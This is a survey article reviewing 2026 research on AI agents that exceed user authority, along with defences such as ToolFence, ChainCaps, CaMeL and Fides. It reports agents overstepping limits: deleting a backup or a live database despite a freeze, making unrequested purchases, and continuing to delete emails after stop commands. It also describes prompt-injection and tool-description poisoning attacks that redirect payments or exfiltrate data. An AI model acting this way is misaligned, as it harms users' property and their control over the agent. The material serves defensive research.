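- A user asked for one hour of access for Tom from ten the next morning. The request was valid and complete, but the agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that does not exist.
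- A user asked for access every week, which the function cannot provide. The agent should have said so, but it granted permanent access.
- A user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving times. The agent should have asked, but it opened the lock to the guest for the whole day.

The agent called the correct function each time, so a list of permitted functions would have allowed all three calls. Ordinary software can catch the impossible date. A rule on arguments, like those in Progent, could forbid permanent access if somebody thought to write it beforehand. The full day is the hardest to catch because it is a reasonable value that the user never chose.

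Feng and colleagues built a tool that searches for such errors. It divides the possible values of each argument into classes, such as valid dates, illogical dates and missing dates, and writes an everyday request for each class. It then rewords the request without changing its meaning, and a small language model predicts which versions are most likely to confuse the agent. They applied it to 80 functions with 233 arguments, in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work.

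Across the three models in the main test, the tool found at least one error in 45.5% to 85.4% of the classes, depending on the model, the area and the kind of request. A class counts if any one of several rewordings chosen to cause trouble leads to an error, so an agent that usually gets a request right can still score badly, and these percentages are not failure rates. The models are also old and mostly small, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes with dates. But when a request omits the times, a better model has no more information about them than a worse one and can only be more likely to ask.

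### Deleting more than the user asked

Coding agents usually have a shell, so their set of functions barely limits what they can do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often these agents do damaging or intrusive things on harmless tasks. The researchers call an action overeager if the prompt doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys.

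In the paper's main example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Of the four products in the example (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands), three deleted the backup. The task required deleting files, so no list of allowed functions could have permitted the right deletions and blocked the wrong one.

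The benchmark has 500 such scenarios, and Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials with various pairings of the four products and six models. They admitted a scenario only if an agent could complete the task without setting off any of its traps and a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted overeager one. To determine whether a trial counted as overeager, they applied fixed rules to a log of the agent's actions and the state of the files.

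Many scenarios included a paragraph stating what the user consented to. This could distort the measurement, because an agent given an explicit boundary has much less to infer. In 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in that paragraph, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 was never overeager with the paragraph and was overeager in 17.1% of cases without it. Removing the paragraph raised the rates for two other models by 17.2 and 11.9 percentage points.

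The size of that effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 pairs by hand. The difference for GLM-4.6 was 17.1 points on those pairs but only 2.6 in the large benchmark, where the wording, the files and the number of distractions also varied at random. None of their tests on the varied features was statistically significant. Results on the small set also changed between rounds, with one model's rate without the paragraph at 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another. A statement of scope may help a great deal in some situations, but these figures don't show that it helps much in general.

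The software around the model made a larger difference. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was overeager in 1.1% of scenarios in OpenHands, 5.4% in Codex CLI, 10.4% in Gemini CLI and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands stopping to ask whether to continue, while the other three go ahead by default. That is plausible, but the products also differ in their built-in instructions and in how they run the model, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. Despite its caution, OpenHands completed more of the tasks than Claude Code, 74.8% against 69.9%.

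A person rechecked 50 of the verdicts and found no overeager trials that the rules had missed, but about a quarter of the trials the rules flagged were false alarms. The false alarms all came from one type of scenario, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than reported. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks across four agents and five models. It builds its scenarios to elicit that behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents overreach in everyday work.

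### Ordinary pressure and planted instructions

The study that opens with Emily's inbox covers a wider range of tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues built its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised. They turned each case into a task, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure, which brought the total to 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and at least one action the user had not authorised.

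In their example of a completed task with overreach, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, then gives the user the correct fix. A test of whether the agent solved the problem would record a success.

Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions possible in the agents' sandbox to see what agents do when nothing stops them. The results therefore describe the models' own restraint, not the protection that a restricted runtime would give. Restrictions would have prevented some of the overreach. In the forum case, it would have been enough to give the agent a function for reading posts but none for writing them. In another task, the agent was supposed to find a target figure in its workspace, but it searched the user's home directory and read a private finance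 file there. A function list that permitted reading files would have allowed this, but a sandbox that confined the agent to its own folder would have prevented it.

Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, and the rate was nearly the same among completed tasks (19.1%). It ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. Reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overreach.

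Zhang, Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one. Every task in their benchmark is based on a case in which an agent overreached, and contains something that encourages overreach. Agents may well overreach less often on ordinary tasks. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions that its designers listed, so it misses any other overreach in the same runs.

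The comparisons between matched tasks are more reliable than the overall rate. In each of 87 pairs, one version contained a planted instruction or a forged authorisation, and the other contained only an ordinary pressure, such as an unclear task scope, a permitted route that took more steps than a shortcut, or a colleague with no authority arguing that an extra step was reasonable. The agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% under attack. These rates don't show that injection is less dangerous, since a real attacker can choose the target and keep trying. But a defence aimed only at hostile text would leave a large share of the overreach in these tasks unaddressed.

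In another 91 pairs, the forbidden action caused direct harm in one version but not in the other. The agents overreached in 17.9% of runs on the version with direct harm and 20.8% of runs on the version without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overreach in the benchmark, and a test that measured only damage would have missed it.

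The agents could also contact a simulated user, played by a language model, who answered questions and refused any forbidden action they proposed. They contacted the user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. The overreach rate was 14.0% in those runs and 21.6% in the rest, and the association remained after adjustment for the model, framework, reasoning effort and area of work. Asking may not have caused the difference, because an agent that has noticed a boundary is more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. Zhang, Li and colleagues want studies with real users, who can be unavailable, change their minds or tire of confirming things, before anyone treats the association as causal.

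### Reported failures

Two studies from 2026 have tried to classify failures that people have reported from actual use, which benchmarks cannot show. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents counted under several. The incidents came from two public databases that draw mostly on news reports. The most relevant kind, "boundary violation", covers systems that reach further or do more than the user understood they had delegated. It applied to 261 incidents, but 170 of those involved systems with little autonomy, including a photo tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. The other 91 involved agents acting more independently.

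In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. As with any browser agent, a list of permitted functions could not have allowed the search while blocking the purchase. In another incident, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit order to freeze all changes.

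Summer Yue of Meta described a similar loss of control in February 2026. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, began deleting messages in bulk from a Gmail inbox and, according to Wang and colleagues, kept going despite repeated commands to stop. They classify this as a failed intervention because the user noticed the problem but couldn't regain control. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletions.

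For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, some centred on coding and others on AI agents more broadly, and used a language model to find 6,623 users' descriptions of failures. The resulting taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups. One group, failures at the boundary of the agent's autonomy, makes up 15.7% of the descriptions. Agents that acted outside the task account for 7.5% of all descriptions, nearly half of this group, and agents that took a serious step without asking account for another 4.2%. The group also includes the opposite complaint, that an agent asked for permission when it should have carried on, but this accounts for only 1.2%.

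None of these percentages measures how often agents overreach, because people post about failures that annoy or alarm them and journalists report newsworthy ones. Mittal and colleagues checked this by showing 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures and asking which they had encountered. Their answers were unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit. The same users tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, so much serious overreach probably goes unreported.

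## Attacks that need only permitted functions

An attacker who can place text where an agent will read it may need only the functions the agent is permitted to use. In published attacks of this kind, the attacker can change an argument of the call the user expects, the description that leads the model to a function, the content of the agent's answer, or the time at which an instruction takes effect.

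### A changed argument to the expected function

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) contrasts two attacks. In the first, a user asks for a summary of a Slack conversation, and a planted message gets the agent to search the user's cloud storage for a private file and send it to an outsider. Summarising needs neither of those functions, so allowing only the functions the task needs stops the attack. In the second, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and names the file that identifies the payee, but a message from a different source leads the agent to pay the same amount into another account. The same restriction doesn't stop this attack, because the task itself requires the agent to read a file and make a payment.

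This attack works because the model has to infer the right argument from text. The user meant to pay whoever the bill names, but the attacker has added other text for the model to read. A list of permitted functions can still limit the agent to those needed to pay a bill, so the attacker cannot also make it delete files.

Li and colleagues counted these attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's goal. In 524 of them, the attacker needs at least one function that the user's task does not. In 85, the attacker needs only different arguments to the task's own functions, and the other 20 contain no comparable harmful call. Banking accounts for 42 of the 85, probably because so many banking tasks already involve a payment. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had reported in *AgentDojo* that the task's own functions are enough for the attack in 17%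 of cases, which matches the 85 and the 20 combined. These shares describe a test set, and a real attacker who knew which functions were permitted could choose a goal that needs only those.

The change can look ordinary. In an example from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a friend has sent the user too much money for a dinner, and the agent's task is to pay the friend back. A note attached to the friend's transfer requests that the refund go to the friend's sister instead. Across ten AgentDojo tasks, every model acted on requests like this more often than on text written as an injection, and AgentDojo's own attack had no effect on any of them. Resisting text that looks like an attack is not much help when the request might be genuine. Paying the sister is overreach if the user would not let the friend decide who gets the money, but the user never said whether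 they would.

The wording of the task also matters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever some document called for than when the user named the action, even if the agent had to look up the details. The bill is in the safer group, where the user names the action, since the user has at least asked for a payment.

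### Binding an argument to its source

Progent can write a rule that restricts payments to a specific payee, but only after the payee has been identified. ToolFence can record before then where the payee's details must come from.

Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate language model receives the user's request and a reviewed catalogue of functions, and writes a set of permissions. Each permission names a function, usually limits how many times the agent may use it, and sets one of three conditions on each argument:

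- The value must match one stated in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The value must come from a named source that the agent has read during this task.
- The agent may choose the value freely, because the argument carries no authority.

If the user states the amount of the bill, the first condition applies to the amount and the second to the payee. When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary software compares the payee with what the agent read from the bill. It allows a payment to the account in the bill, but refuses one to an account that appeared only in another message, or any payment before the agent has opened the bill. A function's output can supply a value but never create a permission. An allowed payment uses up the permission, so the agent cannot pay the bill twice.

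The first set of permissions may leave out a step the task turns out to need, such as searching a drive for the file the user wants to attach. A second isolated model then reviews the missing permission and can grant it.

Ignoring every instruction in retrieved content would break legitimate tasks. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks the agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to fetch it and enter it on a confirmation page. The user never mentioned a code or a mailbox, but the agent cannot log in without following these instructions. ToolFence therefore leaves the text alone and checks whether each resulting call fits permissions derived from the user's request. Where the agent sends the code also matters, since one of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo is to have the agent read a security code from the mailbox and email it to a stranger.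 The login case is an illustration, not one of ToolFence's test results.

### How well the binding works

In tests with the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 21.2% of cases without a defence and in none with ToolFence. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence, down from 66.3% without it. On the other three benchmarks, this drop ranged from 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. In a sample of 200 runs, ToolFence raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks where values come from, took 81.7 seconds.

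Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts switched off, using Llama 3.3 70B on the ASB benchmark. Without the conditions on arguments, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Without the review of missing permissions, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence.

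The tests that produced the zero on AgentDojo used fixed attack templates that nobody had adapted to ToolFence, so the result is not a guarantee. Figures for tasks completed under attack can also be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a flaw in AgentDojo's bill task, where the planted text replaces the payment details, so the agent cannot pay the bill even if it resists the attack.

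Another experiment used recorded and constructed proposals for calls, 285 of which were unauthorised. Checking only the function let through about 89% of these. Adding the check on sources reduced this to 84.5% in AgentDojo's banking tasks and 79.6% on ASB. The improvement was small, but most of the unauthorised proposals were calls at the wrong stage of the task or repeats of earlier calls, which a check on sources isn't meant to catch. Adding checks on the stage and the number of uses reduced the number that got through to five, and the full system accepted every legitimate proposal.

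All five came from one task, in which the user's request included the attacker's account and said it belonged to a "new landlord". Because the account was in the request, a check on its origin had to accept it. Li and colleagues regard this as an inherent limit of the method. The same limit would apply if the attacker had altered the bill, because the false account would come from the file the user named. Knowing the source also would not correct the honest mistake with the Q3 summary, because the right and wrong addresses are in the same directory.

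ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks spread their instructions over several records so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step. These attacks succeeded in 76.3% of cases against Qwen3-max without a defense and in 29.4% with ToolFence. Li and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the agent mistaking false records for legitimate next steps, and partly to the reviewing model, which sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

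### Misleading function descriptions

A list of permitted functions identifies them by name, but a model chooses among them largely by their descriptions, which each function's publisher writes. An attacker exploits the fact that the model must infer which function a request calls for.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models pairs of functions that did the same thing and edited the description of one. They tested both orders because models tend to prefer whichever function comes first. Adding one sentence that praised the function led GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B to use the edited function about seven times as often as the original, and combining edits raised this to more than eleven times. A list of permitted functions that includes both does not affect which one the model picks. A list with only one function for each job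 would remove the choice.

A function's description can also change how the agent uses other functions. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) added functions with malicious descriptions to the catalogues of 45 real MCP servers. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called a legitimate function to do the harm. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded across 20 model configurations. Attacks that altered an argument of the call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. The other attacks tried to get the agent to call a legitimate function for an unrelated purpose. They succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user had asked for what the malicious function claimed to do, and in 26.7% when the user had asked for something else.

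Rejecting calls to the malicious function would not have stopped any of these attacks, since the agent never needed to call it. A list of permitted functions helps only if it keeps the malicious function's description out of the model's context. Removing the function from the catalogue does that, but OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting leaves every description visible to the model. ToolFence bases its permissions only on reviewed descriptions, so a hostile description can still influence what the agent proposes but can't expand its permissions.

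The models in MCPTox are now old. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (July 2026), Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 12 frameworks against 45 attack scenarios, most of them involving descriptions. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Wang, Gao and colleagues had found that more capable models were often easier to attack. This no longer holds for Anthropic's models, whose newest versions resisted best, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. An attack on how the agent fills in arguments again had the highest success rate, 51.9%, but that figure comes from one scenario.

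In 1,067 of the 2,113 successful attacks, the agent passed the attacker's address to a function on the malicious server. A function list that left out that server's functions would have blocked those calls. In 742 others, data or a request reached the attacker's address through the ordinary web functions of a legitimate server, which a list that permits web access would allow.

Comparing names can also fail if two functions share one. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious function had the same name as a legitimate one. The framework Pydantic AI refuses to register such duplicates, and attacks succeeded in 16.6% of its runs, compared with 23% to 26% in nine of the other frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner that checks descriptions for suspicious text. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another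 function for good reason.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studies functions that web pages offer to agents, also suggests that newer models are less easily misled by function descriptions. Five of its attacks relied on how the attacker described a function. These attacks' average success rates were up to 18 percentage points lower against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though two of the five showed no change. Two other attacks, which needed only the malicious function to be present, still succeeded almost every time.

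### A biased answer without any extra call

Debenedetti and colleagues give an example of an attack that isolating functions doesn't stop. A user asks an agent to recommend a hotel, and text in one of the listings gets the model to choose that hotel every time. The agent searches the listings and replies to the user, just as it would without the attack, so there is no function call to refuse and no wrong argument to detect.

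Function restrictions represent what the user wants as a list of permitted operations. This user also wanted an honest comparison of the hotels, which depends on how the model weighs what it reads. The seller's trick that Progent cannot stop also works by influencing that weighing. A list of permitted operations doesn't prevent this, but it can limit the consequences. If the agent can search for hotels but not book them, the user can still look at the alternatives before spending any money.

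Researchers have measured this kind of attack much less than harmful calls. Li and colleagues set aside the 20 AgentDojo pairings that had no comparable call, and they describe most of those as attempts to stop the agent from working, which is not the hotel's aim. The closest evidence is an experiment by Faghih and colleagues, in which a little self-praise was enough to sway a model's choice between two identical functions. Hotels differ in price and location, so a model may be harder to sway when it chooses between them.

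### Instructions that wait for a later task

Debenedetti and colleagues point out that choosing a new function list for each task, which did well in their experiment, has a weakness when a user gives an agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context. An instruction planted during the first task can tell the agent to wait for a later task that brings the function the attack needs.

The attacker relies on the agent treating everything in its context as relevant to the current request, including text left over from earlier requests. A list of permitted functions chosen for each task blocks the attacker's action until a task needs the function, and the attack fails if no task ever does. A standing list that always includes the function does not delay the action.

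AgentDojo did not test this situation. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) have since turned AgentDojo's tasks into series of requests in which later ones reuse earlier results, so an injection can stay inactive until a later request uses the affected material. Clearing the context between tasks does not help if the agent has already saved the injected instruction to persistent memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares this to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves harmful code on a website that then delivers it to later visitors.

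Reported success rates are fairly low so far. In tests by Li and colleagues, attacks through memory alone succeeded in fewer than 5% of 400 cases. That was too few to compare defences, so their main test combined memory attacks with ordinary injections. Shaikh and Montaruli report success rates of 11.5% for memory attacks and 18.2% for a scenario meant to persist from one phase to the next. But each of their runs was a single exchange with the user, so they did not test a real delay.

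ToolFence deals with delayed instructions by limiting each permission to one task and treating everything in the agent's memory as data, including records of the user's past approvals. A planted instruction may still be in memory when the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the payee has to come from the bill.

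## When permitted calls combine into an unpermitted result

A runtime can check the function and arguments of every call and still let an agent disclose private information, because a disclosure can take more than one call. Suppose an agent's task allows it to read confidential records from a company database and update an item on an outside project board. If the agent copies a record into the item, the two calls together disclose the record.

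*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) works through this case with one function that queries a database and another that manages projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system, also called ToolGuardian, checks each function before any agent may use it and rejects any function that both reads sensitive data and communicates with outside services. The database function only reads and the GitHub function only communicates, so both pass. While the agent is running, ToolGuardian checks each call against the task, and both calls pass because the task includes database lookups and project updates. A further rule blocks the workflow if a call that reads sensitive data comes before a call that updates an outside project, unless the policy contains an exception for that flow.

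This rule depends only on the order of the calls, so it applies whether or not the update contains the record. It would also stop an agent that read a record and then closed an unrelated item, unless someone had written an exception.

Ravindran and Deochake tested 12 single calls and 8 combinations, and ToolGuardian judged all 20 correctly. When they removed the rules about combinations from a version they had built in ordinary program code, it still judged all 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight combinations. They designed the rules and the test cases together, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the rules work as intended, and they point out that a rule can always give the same answer and still be wrong.

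### Permission and authority

Computer security distinguishes an actor's permissions, which are the actions the rules allow it to take, from its authority, which is everything it can bring about by taking them. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) traces the distinction to computer scientist Mark Miller's doctoral thesis and proposes formal definitions. The thesis, *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), starts from the problem that separately written programs meant to cooperate may "destructively interfere in unanticipated ways".

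In a mailing-list discussion between Karp and Miller (2026), Alan Karp said that if someone has permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, that person has the authority to make the update. Similarly, the user of Hardy's compiler had no permission to write to the billing file but had the authority to overwrite it through the compiler.

A list of permitted functions sets an agent's permissions. In the GitHub example, the agent has permission to read records and to update the project. Together, these permissions give it the authority to publish the records, even though publishing is not on the list.

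Working out an actor's authority from its permissions is hard in general. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's classic result that it is generally difficult to decide whether an actor could acquire a given right through a series of permitted steps, unless the designer restricts the system.

### Least autonomy

Parisel argues that least privilege is not enough for agents, because a reviewer who goes through permissions one at a time can miss what they allow in combination. An agent may have no access to the payroll, for example, but be able to approve another agent's access to it. Parisel proposes a principle of "least autonomy", under which the reviewer considers an agent's permissions together with those of every agent it can influence.

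To apply it, a security team draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if they can communicate directly. The team keeps only the arrows between agents whose actions reach across distant parts of the organisation. Parisel measures this distance on a tree of departments and resources. If the smallest unit containing two resources is *D* levels below the top, their distance is 2^−(2*D* + 1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Before that factor, two resources in the same department (*D* = 1) are 1/8 apart, and two in different departments (*D* = 0) are 1/2 apart. The team chooses the distance threshold for keeping an arrow. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the remaining arrows.

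The analysis overestimates the danger by design, since an arrow shows that one agent could influence a second, not that the second would obey. Parisel intends it to complement access control by identifying combinations that need a redesign or a runtime check.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, agrees about the problem but proposes a different solution, which is to keep the existing permissions and add a veto over the task. The veto blocks an important action if any mandatory condition fails or is unknown. An agent preparing a medication order from an outdated list would have to refresh the list first, even if all its calls were permitted. The veto catches only problems that somebody has written a check for. In a test on coding tasks written by another company's model, it missed 35 of 79 planted faults.

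### Permission laundering

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for a series of allowed calls that brings data to a place it should not reach. In its example, an agent preparing an executive summary reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent is allowed to make each of these calls, but the salaries were for internal use only. This can happen without an attacker. The paper cites ChainFuzzer, an automated search that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several functions in 19 of 20 real agent applications.

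Their system, ChainCaps, is a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers. It attaches a budget to every value, meaning the set of destinations the value may still reach, and works as follows:

1. A value starts with the budget that somebody has declared for its source.
2. When a function combines values, the result's budget is the intersection of their budgets, so it contains only the destinations that all of them allow. The function's own declaration can narrow it further.
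3. Before a call sends data anywhere, ChainCaps checks that the destination is in the budget of every value that contributed to the call.

The second step can be written as

*B*(*y*) = *P*(*f*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ *B*(*x*₂)

where *y* is the result of applying function *f* to the values *x*₁ and *x*₂, *B* is a value's budget, and *P*(*f*) is the limit declared for the function.

Suppose the salary data has the budget {show to user}, public news has the budget {show to user, send to web}, and the summarising function's limit includes both destinations. Only "show to user" is in all three sets, so the agent can show the summary to the user, but ChainCaps will block any attempt to send it to the web. Translating or reformatting the summary doesn't change this, because intersecting the sets can only remove destinations. Jiang and colleagues prove that ChainCaps allows a call only if its destination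 was in the original budget of every source that contributed, unless someone has issued a signed, single-use token for that particular request.

ChainCaps cannot detect which parts of the model's context influenced its output, so it keeps one budget for the whole context and narrows it with every value the model reads. Once the model has read the salary file, ChainCaps blocks it from sending even an unrelated sentence to the web. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate scenarios. Resetting the context's budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

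The main test had 82 tasks, of which 56 contained an attack and 26 were ordinary work. Jiang and colleagues ran every task three times with each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Without ChainCaps, attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. With ChainCaps, they succeeded in 0% to 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. The 25% to 68% range doesn't indicate how often such failures happen in normal use, because Jiang and colleagues chose tasks where calls combine badly. Many of the remaining failures involved data that ChainCaps could no longer track, for example when an agent wrote it into a script to run later or passed it between shell commands.

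### Declarations and their weakest link

These results depend on a manifest, a declaration of what each function reads and where its output may go. The guarantee is useless if somebody declares that salary data may go anywhere. Jiang and colleagues compared manifests of different quality:

| Who wrote the manifest | Attacks blocked | Ordinary work completed |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | 100% | 100% |
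| Someone following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Someone without guidance ("naive") | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests were both too loose and too strict, since they let most attacks through and stopped half of the legitimate work.

The checklist's 90.9% looks reassuring, but Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, argues that the share of attacks blocked is the wrong measure. An attacker needs only one badly declared source. If each of *M* declarations is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is (1 − *p*)^*M*, so the chance of at least one hole is

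1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

If *p* is 8%, the chance of at least one hole with three confidential sources is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. With 60, the number Karunanithi assumes for a catalogue of 200 functions, it is more than 99%. A test that measures the share of attacks blocked will give about 92% in both cases.

In practice the errors are correlated. Karunanithi had 15 language models write declarations and found that a model that was too permissive about one source tended to be too permissive about others. Even when the models had been given the organisation's policy, this correlation means that a catalogue of 200 functions behaves as if it rested on about five independent decisions. At the same error rate, the chance of at least one hole is then about 35%. But a catalogue with any holes has them in about 14 sources on average, compared with 5 if the errors were independent.

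Karunanithi also tested 114 real functions from four MCP servers, including 93 functions that return restricted data. The models' declarations, written from the functions' descriptions alone, blocked 89% of attacks on average, but 9 of the 15 models left at least one path open. That number fell to 6 when the models also had the relevant policy. With the policy, the three strongest models made only one such error in 279 decisions, but it left a path open in a catalogue that blocked the other 92 of 93 attacks.

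An open path causes a leak only if an agent takes it, and Karunanithi does not estimate how often that would happen. The analysis also doesn't undermine ChainCaps's method, because correct declarations blocked every attack at every catalogue size. It is a strong argument against relying on declarations that a model wrote in one attempt. Karunanithi recommends testing such declarations against every kind of destination before using them. In one simulation, testing only web addresses found holes in 30% of catalogues, while also testing email and files found them in 99%.

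### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

ChainCaps lets the model read anything and then restricts where the data can go. CaMeL and Fides, two systems from 2025, also keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, the system it builds on. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task, such as finding an email, extracting the sender's address and sending a reply. A separate model, which cannot call functions, reads the email and extracts the address. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the calls. Text planted in the email may change the address that the second model extracts, but it cannot add a step to the program. To catch a bad address, CaMeL tags every value with its sources and permitted readers and checks these tags against a policy before each call.

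In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) model this kind of tracking mathematically and prove that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the system still labels as trusted. CaMeL's own software does not guarantee this. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, Garby and colleagues noticed that it can miss a dependency when a program branches. Suppose a program marks a payment as approved and changes this only if an email contains a complaint. If there is no complaint, "approved" may keep its trusted label even though it depended on the email. In the multi-agent version, untrusted data can also determine which of the planned branches runs.

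Microsoft's Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, allows more flexible planning. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. This is the intersection ChainCaps uses, applied to readers.

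Fides stores untrusted results in variables, so the planning model receives a name such as `#read_emails_0` instead of the emails themselves. If the plan depends on their content, the planning model can query an isolated model whose answer is restricted. For example, a query about whether the emails contain a meeting request can return only yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a planted instruction. The isolated model then extracts the details for the calendar. The planning model may also read a variable in full, but this marks its whole context as untrusted and restricts what it can do afterwards. Planted instructions can still manipulate the isolated model's output, and Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes it return an empty summary.

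### Later tests of CaMeL and Fides

In the original tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Fides's policies stopped every genuine attack in AgentDojo. When there was no attack, the agent completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an agent with no protection. Much of this gap came from tasks that told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies deliberately restrict.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to comparisons like this one in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, because in practice an agent without such protection would have to ask a person before each important action. They instead compared how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3%. Fides finished 50.1%, because it asks only when a call breaks the policy. Prudentia, a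 version of Fides that tells the model about the policies so it can plan around them, finished 59.1%. The tests contained no attacks and assumed that a person would approve each flagged call in a task that the agent completed.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each call. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But Prudentia then treats the whole email as trusted, so the user has to notice anything planted in it before endorsing it.

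Recent evidence on CaMeL is more limited. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested only its separation of planner and reader, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. None of 210 attacks succeeded, and the agent produced a satisfactory summary in nine of ten runs without an attack. The task was a favourable one because the plan did not depend on the page's contents. CaMeL's own tests had shown much larger losses on tasks where it did.

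### Whether a flow policy captures what the user wanted

All these systems enforce rules about where data may go or what may influence a call. They face the same objection as spending limits, because a rule fixed for every request cannot express what a particular user wanted. If every employee may read the Q3 summary, a flow policy won't stop an agent from sending it to the legal team. A disclosure policy also won't stop an agent from deleting the wrong file, because no data leaves the system.

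Fides can allow a disclosure that the user did not intend. For functions that send data out, its usual policy allows a call if every recipient may read the data, or if the agent decided on the call without any influence from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues include the second condition because they assume that a disclosure in a trusted context is intentional. But the model still makes that decision based on its reading of the request. Suppose a user asks the agent to "add the background" to a GitHub item, and the model takes this to include a confidential record. If nothing untrusted has entered the planner's context, Fides will allow the disclosure. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models can misread a user even when all the data is trusted. Kolluri and colleagues say that flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not against misinterpretation.

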